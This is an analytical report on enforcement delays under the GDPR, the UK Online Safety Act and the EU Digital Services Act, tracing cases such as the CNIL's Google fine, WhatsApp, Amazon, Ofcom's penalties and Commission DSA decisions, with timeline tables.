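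Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals with a single lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. Google's European headquarters were in Ireland, so on 1 June the CNIL sent the complaints to the other authorities to establish which should handle them. None of them thought Google had a main establishment in the EU in the legal sense, because its American parent company made all the decisions about Android, its phone software. In August the Irish authority said in a newspaper that it was not Google's lead authority. Without a lead authority, each national authority could act on its own territory.

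In September the CNIL's inspectors went through the steps of creating a Google account on a new Android phone. According to the EDPB's *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), which reprints the CNIL's press release, they found that Google had scattered essential information across several documents, and that a user needed up to five or six actions to find out how Google used data for advertising or tracked location. The descriptions were also vague, and both failings breached the duty of transparency.

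The CNIL also found that Google had no valid consent for personalised ads. To create an account, users had to tick a box agreeing to all of Google's uses of their data at once, so their consent was not specific. Users who clicked "More options" found a setting for personalised ads, but Google had already ticked it, so their consent was not unambiguous either. Users were also not well enough informed, because they could not tell how many Google services would combine their data. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million.

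Google appealed to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (Council of State), which received its petition on 16 May 2019. Google argued first that the Irish authority should have handled the case. The Council of State (2020) rejected this because Google's Irish company had no power over the disputed processing when the CNIL imposed the fine. The Irish company received new responsibilities for European data on 22 January 2019, one day after the fine, so the CNIL had acted just before it would have lost this basis for handling the case.

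On transparency, Google said it had followed the Board's recommendation to present information in layers. The judges agreed that the first layer need not contain everything, but found Google's too general for such intrusive processing. Users had to go to page 68 of a document to find a link about how long Google kept their data, and even there some of the information was incomplete. The judges said people should be able to work out the consequences of the processing in advance and not be "caught off guard".

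Google also argued that its way of collecting consent complied with the CNIL's 2013 recommendations. The judges gave this argument no weight because the recommendations were based on the 1995 Directive, which no longer applied. A legal concept could therefore carry over from the old law even though companies could no longer rely on the old guidance about it.

The court upheld the fine in full on 19 June 2020. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *French Highest Administrative Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine against Google* explains that the court is the first and last to hear appeals from the CNIL, so the fine was final. The judges added that the CNIL did not have to specify what Google should have done instead. Other firms learned that five clicks were too many in Google's case, but not how many would have been acceptable.

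### Consent in the EU Court of Justice

Only the EU Court of Justice can settle the meaning of consent for all member states, because a French judgment does not bind courts in the others. The Court partly did so while Google's appeal was pending. In *Planet49*, decided on 1 October 2019, it held that consent must be active and informed, and that a pre-ticked box for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, does not count. The Conseil d'État relied on that ruling against Google. In *Fashion ID*, also decided in 2019, the Court held that website operators who embed a social network's plug-in can count as controllers and share responsibility with the network.

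*Planet49* added a specific rule to the broad standard for consent: a pre-ticked box does not count. Any firm in the EU could now check its own forms for such boxes without having to interpret "unambiguous". Other questions about consent stayed open. Google had asked the French judges to refer one of them to the EU Court, which was whether the first screen must let people choose purpose by purpose, or whether a single click may cover everything if a link leads to the detailed choices. The judges declined, holding that the consent Google had obtained was invalid anyway because users had too little information and the box was pre-ticked.

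Declining to refer Google's case to the EU Court saved time. The Court registered *Planet49* in 2017 and ruled in October 2019, at least 21 months later. A similar wait would have delayed the end of Google's case until about March 2022, nearly four years after the GDPR began to apply.

### The delays in national cases

Every row below starts on the application date, 25 May 2018.

| Measure | End | Delay |
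|---|---|---|
| First fine, if the Portuguese decision dates from July | 17 July 2018 | 53 days |
| First fine with an undisputed date (Austrian café) | 12 September 2018 | About 3½ months |
| Contested case (Google, France) | 21 January 2019 | Just under 8 months |
| EU ruling that a pre-ticked box is not consent | 1 October 2019 | About 16 months |
| Final ruling (Google, France) | 19 June 2020 | About 2 years 1 month |
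| Final ruling (Austrian Post) | Still open on 27 December 2024 | At least 6 years 7 months |

The Google case took less than a quarter of the time that the British principles took to reach their High Court ruling. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since the final ruling came about four years and two months after the GDPR's adoption, and the judges applied an idea of consent that goes back to the 1995 Directive. But the French case also moved quickly at every stage. The complaints arrived in the first week, the CNIL did not have to negotiate a decision with other authorities, and French procedure gave Google one month to answer the charges and fifteen days, which the CNIL doubled, to answer the reply. The €50 million fine also made an appeal worthwhile, which the small PPI fines had not done.

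National cases can also be slow. Austria's authority fined the national postal service €18 million on 29 October 2019 (the date in Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2772*). The Federal Administrative Court overturned the fine on 26 November 2020, according to OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Developments in Austrian Case Law*. According to the law firm CMS, a higher court then annulled that judgment, and the Federal Administrative Court imposed a new fine of €16 million on 27 December 2024. The postal service appealed again. Because this case is unfinished, an average of finished cases would exclude it, though it would include Google's.

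## Large cross-border GDPR cases and the courts, 2018 to 2026

The French authority could fine Google within eight months because no other authority was entitled to lead the case. Most large technology companies do have a main establishment in the EU, so a single national authority leads the cases against them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and now Google, and Luxembourg's authority leads for Amazon. The largest of these cases have taken years, and many are still in the courts.

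### The one-stop shop, step by step

A cross-border case under the one-stop shop can go through six steps.

1. A person complains to any data protection authority, usually the one in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.
2. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
3. It sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the company has many users. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
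4. The lead authority revises the draft to meet the objections or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which settles it with a binding decision, normally within a month or two.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, which must follow the Board's.
6. The company can appeal in the courts of the lead authority's country.

The GDPR sets deadlines for the objections, the Board's decision and the final decision. For the investigation, it requires only that the lead authority submit a draft decision "without delay", so an investigation can go on for years without breaching a fixed time limit.

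Authorities can often settle a disagreement without the Board. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, when another authority objected to an Irish draft about Microsoft's handling of a user's request for their data, the two agreed on a revision that everyone accepted. Disagreements can also end up in court. In December 2022 the Board ordered the Irish authority to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to widen an investigation. The General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice, rejected the claim on 29 January 2025, more than two years after the order.

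### WhatsApp

The case against WhatsApp went through every step. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, gives the main dates. After complaints from users and non-users of WhatsApp, the Irish authority opened a general inquiry in December 2018 into whether the company told people enough about how it used their data. It sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020. They could not agree on parts of the draft, so the dispute went to the Board.

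PPC Land (2026) reports that the Board's decision of 28 July 2021 required the Irish authority to find additional breaches and impose a substantially higher fine. The authority announced a fine of €225 million on 2 September.

WhatsApp challenged the final decision in the Irish courts and asked the General Court to annul the Board's decision, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's note. On 7 December 2022, the General Court refused to hear the annulment case, reasoning that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court.

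On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. The Board's decision bound the Irish authority and left it no discretion over the breaches, so the decision directly changed WhatsApp's legal position and WhatsApp could sue. The General Court must now decide whether the company broke the GDPR.

The EU courts had by then spent more than four years deciding whether they could hear the case, about twice as long as the Irish authority had taken to investigate it. No public report of a ruling on the merits had appeared by early December 2026. The transparency duty has applied since 25 May 2018, so at least eight years and six months have passed without a final ruling on what it required of WhatsApp. Either side can appeal the General Court's next judgment on points of law, and the last such appeal took more than three years.

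The pending case also briefly delayed another one. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the Irish courts to pause its appeal against a different decision until the EU courts had ruled in the WhatsApp case. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed this on 12 May 2025, holding that judges should pause a case only sparingly and to avoid injustice.

The February judgment could slow enforcement, because companies can now challenge the same fine in a second court. It could also help settle the law sooner, since national courts across the EU give weight to an EU court's reading of the GDPR.

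### Amazon

La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that had complained about Google, filed a complaint with the French authority about Amazon's personalised advertising on 28 May 2018, according to PPC Land's timeline. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, opened an investigation on 5 April 2019. On 15 July 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, then a record under the GDPR, and ordered the company to change its practices or pay €746,000 a day.

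The dispute was about a broad standard in the GDPR, which lets a company use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest" if the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Amazon relied on this ground to choose which advertisements to show. It told Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg news outlet, that in 2018 it had faced an ambiguous law without clear guidance on personalised advertising. That complaint has some merit, but the 1995 Directive already contained the legitimate interest ground.

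Amazon appealed in October 2021, and that December a judge suspended the orders to change its practices. The first court did not hold its hearing until 9 January 2024 (CNPD, 2025), and it upheld the fine on 18 March 2025. On 12 March 2026 a higher court, the Administrative Court, confirmed that Amazon had not been entitled to rely on legitimate interest and had not given users proper information, but it annulled the fine.

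Paperjam reports that the court faulted the CNPD for not examining whether Amazon broke the law intentionally or negligently, and for imposing a fine almost automatically, without considering whether a milder measure would be enough.

The requirement to establish fault comes from two Court of Justice judgments of 5 December 2023, more than two years after the fine. One of them was the German case that freed authorities from having to name a responsible individual. The Luxembourg court applied both judgments to the earlier fine because the Court of Justice's interpretation of a law applies from the date the law took effect. An authority that enforces a new law before the courts have clarified it therefore risks having its decision annulled because of a later ruling. The slow appeal increased that risk. If the Luxembourg courts had finished before December 2023, the fine might well have survived.

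By the hearing on 8 January 2026, Amazon had switched to asking for users' consent, and the CNPD accepted the new practice as compliant. In its statement on the ruling, the CNPD (2026) called this change the main result of its work. The change is real, but both sides confirmed it more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

The fine is still undecided. In RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), published on 27 August, the CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, said that it was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities and that it was too early to say when the decision would come. The CNPD must show that Amazon was at least negligent and that any fine is proportionate.

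Every delay below starts on the application date, 25 May 2018.

| Measure | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Contested case (Amazon) | 15 July 2021 | Just under 3 years 2 months |
| Contested case (WhatsApp) | 2 September 2021 | About 3 years 3 months |
| Final Luxembourg ruling on Amazon's breaches | 12 March 2026 | About 7 years 9½ months |
| Settled penalty for Amazon | Still open on 27 August 2026 | At least 8 years 3 months |
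| Final ruling (WhatsApp) | Still open in early December 2026 | At least 8 years 6 months |

### The dispute over Ireland's caseload

Critics and the Irish authority have published very different figures for how many cases the authority finishes. The best-known figure comes from *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. It found that 98% of the major cross-border cases that Ireland led were unresolved. Ireland led 164 cases in May 2021, according to a Board document. Freedom of information requests showed that it had sent four draft decisions to other authorities in the GDPR's first three years, which left 160 cases without a draft. Spain had produced 41 drafts with a smaller budget.

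The Data Protection Commission replied in March 2022 that such commentary lacked context. It had received 969 valid complaints as lead authority by the end of 2021 and had concluded 634, or 65%. It also pointed out that the 164 cases were entries in a shared register, and that one entry can contain many complaints, for example from everyone who asked the same company to erase their data.

Both figures can be right, because they count different things. Ryan and Toner treated a case as unresolved until Ireland had sent a draft decision. That overstates the failure, because it counts settled disputes as unresolved, and some of the 164 cases may have been only months old. The Irish authority counted every closed complaint, however it ended. Of the 634, it had settled 544 by agreement between the complainant and the company, the complainant had stopped pursuing 82, and only eight had ended in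 any other way.

A settlement may be enough for a person who wants their data back, but it does not clarify for other companies what the GDPR requires, and Irish law treats the complaint as withdrawn. Draft decisions are the better measure of how quickly broad duties acquire an established meaning.

Draft decisions have since also become harder to count. Ireland's Data Protection Commission noted in 2022 that new Board guidelines required it to record even an amicable settlement as a formal decision through the cooperation procedure. By then it had circulated nine draft decisions. By 30 September 2023 it had submitted 366 complaint-based cases to the procedure, according to its *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* (2023). The new requirement probably explains much of the increase, and repeating Ryan and Toner's method today would make Ireland look far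 more productive than it is.

The campaign group noyb (None Of Your Business), which complained about Google on the GDPR's first day, publishes how long its own complaints take. As of July 2024, its closed complaints at the Irish authority had taken an average of one year and four months, while its pending ones had been open for an average of three years and 22 days. These figures cover only noyb's complaints, including some against purely Irish organisations, so they do not describe the authority's whole caseload. They do show unfinished-case bias clearly, since the average for closed complaints is less than half the average for pending ones.

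| Source and date | What it counts | What counts as finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and Toner, May 2021 | Register entries that Ireland led | A draft decision sent to other authorities | 4 of 164 (2%) |
| Data Protection Commission, end of 2021 | Valid complaints that Ireland led | Any closure | 634 of 969 (65%) |
| Data Protection Commission, 30 September 2023 | The same | Any closure | 1,097 of 1,389 (79%) |
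| Data Protection Commission, end of 2025 | The same | Any closure | 1,519 of 1,927 (79%) |
| noyb, July 2024 | noyb's own complaints in Ireland | Any closure | Closed: 1 year 4 months; pending: 3 years 22 days |

The share of concluded complaints was the same in 2023 and 2025, but the number of open ones rose from 292 to 408. By September 2023 the Irish authority had concluded 92% of its complaints from 2018, which left about a dozen open after about five years. In 2022 it said that many of its old open complaints were waiting for an inquiry to end, and inquiries are where the meaning of the GDPR's broad duties is disputed.

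The Irish authority issued seven final cross-border decisions in 2025 and had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year. At that rate it would need more than seven years to clear them, even if it opened no new ones.

### How much of the fines Ireland has collected

Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines by the end of 2025, about two thirds of the €6.11 billion that CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) had recorded across all countries by 1 March 2026. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put Ireland's total in September at about €4.5 billion and the amount paid at barely €20 million, less than half of one percent.

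Irish law accounts for most of the gap between fines imposed and fines collected. The Data Protection Commission says that a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and that an appeal stops collection. In The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), the commission said that most of the unpaid fines were under appeal. Companies are therefore contesting most of the unpaid sum, so its size is little evidence of whether they will pay if they lose.

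The only fine Ireland collected in 2025 was €125,000 from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body that had reported malware on a server holding students' grant applications. The Board accepted every finding and did not oppose the fine in court, but the court did not confirm it until 16 December 2025, seven years and one month after the Board reported the breach on 16 November 2018. The case was domestic and Ireland had no other authorities to consult, so the one-stop shop cannot be the only cause of delay.

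At the end of 2025, the Irish courts were still deciding what rules would apply to the large appeals. In November 2024, LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine. The High Court agreed to decide four preliminary questions first, including how closely a judge may re-examine the authority's decision and whether a company may bring new evidence. It heard arguments in December 2025 and had not ruled by the end of the year. Meta asked the court to try the same questions in two of its own appeals, but the court refused because this would duplicate the work.

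Courts can also suspend orders that would change a company's conduct while it appeals. In April 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China and ordered it to stop the transfers if it did not comply within six months. TikTok argued that obeying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. On 13 November the High Court suspended the orders until the appeal ends, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the authority's challenge to the suspension.

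GDPR fines often come years after the conduct they punish. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million for using location data unlawfully and unfairly, after an investigation that began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). Some of the complaints dated from 2018. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over software that shut down drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines on the company are also unresolved.

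### The 2025 reform

To speed up cross-border cases, the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules to the GDPR without changing its duties. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the changes. Authorities will apply the same admissibility test wherever a person files a complaint. Complainants and companies will have the right to be heard and to see preliminary findings. Ordinary investigations should end within 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit.

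Pingen mentions no penalty for an authority that misses a deadline, and no rule that would then decide the case automatically. The GDPR already lets people sue an authority that fails to deal with their complaint, and a fixed deadline should make such a lawsuit easier to argue. But suing a regulator is slow and expensive. noyb brought a case in 2023 over the Irish authority's alleged failure to investigate further issues in three complaints against Meta's services. It withdrew the case in January 2025 and paid part of the authority's costs.

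The new limits would have shortened some cases much more than others. The Irish authority took two years to produce its WhatsApp draft, so a 15-month limit would have saved about nine months of a dispute that has lasted nearly eight years. In the Amazon case it might have saved a year. The limits would have saved the most time in the Google location case, where the fine came more than five and a half years after the investigation began. None of them applies to the courts, where the WhatsApp and Amazon cases have spent most of their time.

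The reform has also been slow. The European Commission proposed it on 4 July 2023, Parliament and the Council adopted it on 26 November 2025, and it entered into force on 1 January 2026. It applies only from 2 April 2027, almost three years and nine months after the proposal. An authority that opens an ordinary investigation that day will have until 2 July 2028 to finish it, more than ten years after the GDPR began to apply.

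## Online safety law in the UK and the EU, 2019 to 2026

The UK and the EU wrote their online safety laws while the first large GDPR cases were moving slowly, and each law avoids one cause of that delay. The UK made its regulator, Ofcom, write codes of practice before the main duties applied, so that firms would know in advance what counted as compliance. The EU put the European Commission in charge of supervising the largest platforms, so their cases don't depend on the authority in the country where a company has its headquarters. Both laws still centre on a broad duty for platforms to assess the risks their services create and take proportionate steps to reduce them.

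### From white paper to binding duties in the UK

The British government published its Online Harms White Paper on 8 April 2019, proposing that companies owe their users a "duty of care", enforced by an independent regulator. A draft bill followed in May 2021. Ministers then spent more than a year arguing over whether platforms should have to deal with content that is legal but harmful to adults, and dropped most of that requirement in late 2022. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the white paper.

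No platform could breach its safety duties on that day because they had not yet taken effect. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), services had to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content by 16 March 2025, and the duty to protect users from that content started the next day. The assessment of risks to children was due by 24 July 2025, and the duty to protect them started on 25 July.

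The wait was built into the Act. Its safety duties do not apply until the first codes are in force, and its deadline for risk assessments runs from the day Ofcom publishes guidance on them. Parliament chose this order because the Act requires "proportionate" measures, and a forum with two volunteer moderators cannot tell from that word whether it needs a third. The Act also protects services that follow a code, but they cannot use that protection until a code exists. If the duties had applied in October 2023, Ofcom would have had to decide what "proportionate" meant in the same decision that penalised a service for getting it wrong.

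Ofcom published draft codes on illegal content on 9 November 2023, two weeks after the Act passed. Consultation and redrafting took 13 months, and Ofcom published the final text on 16 December 2024. The codes then went before Parliament. According to its *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026), Ofcom formally issued them on 24 February 2025, and the duties began 21 days later.

The codes are much more specific than the Act. They recommend, for example, that a service name a senior person who is accountable for compliance, and that certain services compare uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images. Firms had the final codes three months before the duty applied, whereas firms under the GDPR had the final guidelines on transparency only about six weeks before. But waiting for the codes meant that for almost 17 months after the Act passed, a platform that did nothing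 about illegal content broke no safety duty.

Revising the codes is slow too. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) opened a consultation on additional measures on 30 June 2025, before the children's duties began, and Ofcom has since published a final statement on it. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced tougher rules on that material on 16 November 2026, sixteen and a half months after the consultation opened. An amended code then needs about two more months, so measures announced that day are unlikely to take effect through a code before January 2027.

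### What Ofcom has fined firms for

Ofcom started investigating soon after the first duties applied. By October 2025 it had looked into 69 platforms, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Ofcom publishes enforcement update* (2025). Its fines fall into three types, only one of which tests the broad duty.

The simplest type of enforcement punishes a firm for not answering Ofcom's information requests. The duty to answer needs no code of practice and little interpretation, and it produced the first fine under the Act. Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act* gives the dates. Ofcom opened an investigation into 4chan, an American message board, on 10 June 2025 and provisionally found on 13 August that it had not answered an information request. Two weeks later 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington to stop the enforcement. On 13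 October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Slaughter and May's *UK and EU ramp up online safety enforcement* notes that 4chan's risk assessment was one of the documents Ofcom had requested, but Ofcom did not rule on the broader duty to assess risk when it imposed the fine.

Most of the larger fines concern age checks on pornography. The Act requires sites to use "highly effective" means of keeping children away from it. There could be long arguments about whether a particular face scan meets this standard, but a site with no age check fails it on any reading. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs a network of pornography sites, £1 million on 4 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined 8579 LLC GBP 1.4 million* records a larger fine on 23 February 2026, of which £1.35 million was for breaching the children's safety duties. The same database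 has entries for Youngtek Solutions in May and the site Fapello in July.

Fines for breaching the broad duty on illegal content are rarer. The clearest case is an online suicide forum that Ofcom has chosen not to name. It was fined £950,000 and had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK (Antoniou, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*, 2026). Another case is 4chan, which Ofcom fined again in 2026 over age checks, transparency and the assessment of illegal content (RPC, *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*, 2026).

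| Provider | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 13 October 2025 | £20,000, plus up to £6,000 in daily fines | Unanswered information requests |
| AVS Group | 4 December 2025 | £1 million | Age checks |
| 8579 LLC | 23 February 2026 | £1.4 million | £1.35 million for age checks, the rest for a separate breach |
| Suicide forum | 13 May 2026 | £950,000 | Broad duties on illegal content |
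| Youngtek Solutions | 26 May 2026 | £600,000 | Age checks and unanswered information requests |
| Fapello | 9 July 2026 | £630,000 | £600,000 for age checks, the rest for a separate breach |
| A pornography provider | 4 September 2026 | £730,000 | £700,000 for age checks, £30,000 for an unanswered information request |

### Who has paid

Very few of these firms have paid their fines. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. The letter does not name them, but every fine in the table except 4chan's first is several times larger than £135,000, so AVS, 8579 LLC, the suicide forum and the others had not paid in full by that date. 4chan's first fine is small enough to be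 part of the £135,000, but 4chan is unlikely to have paid it because it is suing Ofcom to block enforcement.

Most unpaid GDPR fines in Ireland are under appeal, whereas the firms that owe Ofcom fines are mostly small, based overseas and without UK assets that bailiffs could seize. Griffiths writes that some deliberately set up in places where the company register reveals little about their owners. To collect a fine, Ofcom may need to find an individual abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment.

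Ofcom's stronger power is to seek a court order requiring payment companies and advertisers to abandon a site or internet providers to block it. The Act allows such an order only while a site is breaching its duties. A firm can therefore avoid the order by blocking British visitors or adding age checks, even if it ignores its fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone, and against sites that have stopped breaching their duties but could easily start again.

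A site can change its conduct without paying its fine. Ofcom (2026) said in its headline announcing the September penalty that the site had introduced age checks, which was the purpose of the duty. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily, since they usually have British assets, but this remains untested because Ofcom has aimed much of its early enforcement at small services.

### The broad duty and the large platforms

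By early December 2026, almost 21 months after the illegal content duties began, there were no public reports of a penalty on a large platform for breaching the broad safety duty.

The suicide forum case shows that Ofcom can apply the broad duty, but it does little to define it. Ofcom opened the case on 9 April 2025, three weeks after the duties began (*Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025). In its provisional decision on 27 February 2026, it alleged that the provider had failed to assess its risks properly and to use proportionate measures against illegal content. It issued its final decision on 13 May 2026. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, and it is hard to think of a reading of "proportionate" that would have excused the forum. A social network with thousands of moderators and a long risk assessment could argue much more convincingly that it has done enough.

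Ofcom has begun cases in which that argument will come up. It opened one on X in January 2026, over images made with the Grok chatbot, and one on Telegram on 21 April, over child sexual abuse material. In September it opened one on Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, which may help settle how good an age check has to be. The most direct test is Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened on 6 October, which covers whether Meta assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children as the Act requires. The suicide forum case took 13 months against a small provider. Meta has far more to say in its defence, and even at the same speed a decision would not arrive until November 2027.

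The law has had some effect on large firms without fines. Ofcom collects and reviews platforms' risk assessments. In December 2025 it reported that it had told 11 providers to do more work on theirs, and that all had sent revised records or further information. One major social media company, which Ofcom did not name, was working through its failings with the enforcement team under the threat of formal action. More than half of the 100 most popular adult services in the UK had introduced age checks, as had X, TikTok, Reddit and Discord. The age checks came quickly, as the children's duties had then applied for only a little over four months.

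The age checks are the strongest evidence of the three, because anybody can visit a site and see whether it has one. A revised risk assessment shows only that a firm has rewritten a document. The remaining harm is harder to measure from outside. When Ofcom obtained commitments from X on hate and terror content in May 2026, it cited evidence from a range of expert groups that pointed to such content persisting on some of the largest social media sites, 14 months after the duty to deal with it began.

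### The Digital Services Act

The EU's law took less time to develop. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 15 December 2020, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 19 October 2022. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act study* (2023) gives the end of August 2023 as the date the DSA began to apply to the first group of very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It applied to other online services from 17 February 2024.

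The DSA contains both broad and specific duties, and the broadest apply only to very large platforms. Each year these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Unlike under the British Act, these duties took effect before there was a code, so platforms wrote their first risk assessments in 2023 without an official statement of what a good one contains.

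Other duties are close to being rules. A very large platform must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it shows and give qualified researchers access to its public data. The ban on designing a website in a way that deceives users is less specific than these duties but more specific than the risk duties.

The Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million on X, on 5 December 2025. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* mentions it alongside Ofcom's penalty on AVS from the same week. The fine concerned X's archive of advertisements, its obstruction of researchers and its blue tick, rather than the risk duties. The tick had once meant that X's predecessor, Twitter, had checked who an account belonged to, but anyone could now buy one. Deciding whether a paid tick deceives people takes some judgement, but much less than deciding whether a platform has done enough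 to protect an election. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so even these narrower questions took it nearly two years. It left X's handling of illegal content, which was part of the same investigation, for later.

Fines under the risk duties came in 2026 and went to shopping sites. Temu was fined €200 million sometime between the X decision and July. On 20 July, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA penalty up to then. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) lists the failings. AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings. It judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look good, while its own tests found counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics still on sale weeks after they were reported. Sellers put products in the wrong category to escape stricter checks, and the site's recommendation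 system promoted illegal products.

Decisions like this show what the DSA's broad duty requires in more detail than its text does. Another marketplace can use the list to check whether it counts its reviewers, uses more than one measure and recommends goods that it later removes. The decision gives much less guidance on elections or children's mental health, which are harder to assess than illegal goods. A platform can order a product and find that it is fake, but it has no similar test for those risks.

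A fine does not end a case either. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan on 26 October. Temu promised a risk analysis designed for its own platform, reliable measures of whether its steps work, and a study of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. On 17 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* alleged that Temu had also broken the duty to reduce the risk.

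### The cases against the social networks

By early December 2026, the Commission had made several preliminary findings against social networks but had fined none of them for breaching the risk duties. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can then inspect the file and reply. The Commission issued one against TikTok in November and one against Meta on 3 December.

The Meta case concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated footage of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta neither studied these tactics properly nor adapted its systems to detect the fake accounts behind the ads. Meta had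 identified the risk of scams in its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged over that period.

The law relies on firms to review themselves every year, but the regulator gave its view on whether the reviews were adequate only after the fourth report. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a provisional conclusion on this part of the case. It has now suggested measures that might be adequate, such as verifying who advertisers are, training the people who review scam reports and exchanging warnings with banks. If the finding stands, Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and it could then go to court.

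The Commission has achieved some of its results through negotiation. Meta agreed to make it easier for people to report illegal content and to challenge its decisions on their posts (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*). These duties are among the more specific ones, and it is fairly easy to agree on what a working complaints button looks like.

Courts have so far done little to clarify the risk duties. In autumn 2025 the General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their designation as very large platforms, and it ruled on how the Commission calculates the supervision fee that platforms pay. Courts have yet to decide what counts as a reasonable and effective measure. A ruling on that is most likely to come from an appeal against one of the 2026 fines.

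### Whether harmful content has fallen

Counting fines cannot establish whether the internet has become safer. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, compared Facebook content from before and after the DSA took effect and found no overall fall in harmful content.

The result is a reason not to assume that a duty works once it is in force, but it is weak evidence that the DSA has failed. The before-and-after comparison has no control group, because the law covers every very large platform in the EU at once. If a war or an election made people angrier in the second period, the law might have kept harmful posts level when they would otherwise have risen. Facebook may also differ from TikTok or Telegram. Much harmful content is legal, so a platform could meet its DSA duties to act on illegal content it knows about and to reduce systemic risks while leaving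 a good deal of harmful content up.

Timing also limits the finding. If platforms respond mainly to penalties, any comparison that ended before December 2025 was too early to detect an effect.

### The delays under the two laws

| Measure | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online Safety Act** | | | |
| White paper to Act | 8 April 2019 | 26 October 2023 | About 4 years 6½ months |
| Act to first safety duties | 26 October 2023 | 17 March 2025 | Just under 1 year 5 months |
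| First fine (4chan) | 17 March 2025 | 13 October 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Fine for breaching the broad duties (suicide forum) | 17 March 2025 | 13 May 2026 | Just under 1 year 2 months |
| Contested case against a large platform | 17 March 2025 | Still open in early December 2026 | At least 1 year 8½ months |
| **Digital Services Act** | | | |
| Proposal to adoption | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 | About 1 year 10 months |
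| Adoption to first application | 19 October 2022 | End of August 2023 | About 10 months |
| First fine (X) | End of August 2023 | 5 December 2025 | About 2 years 3 months |
| Fine for breaching the risk duties | End of August 2023 | No later than 20 July 2026 | At most 2 years 11 months |
| Final ruling on the risk duties | End of August 2023 | Still open in early December 2026 | At least 3 years 3 months |

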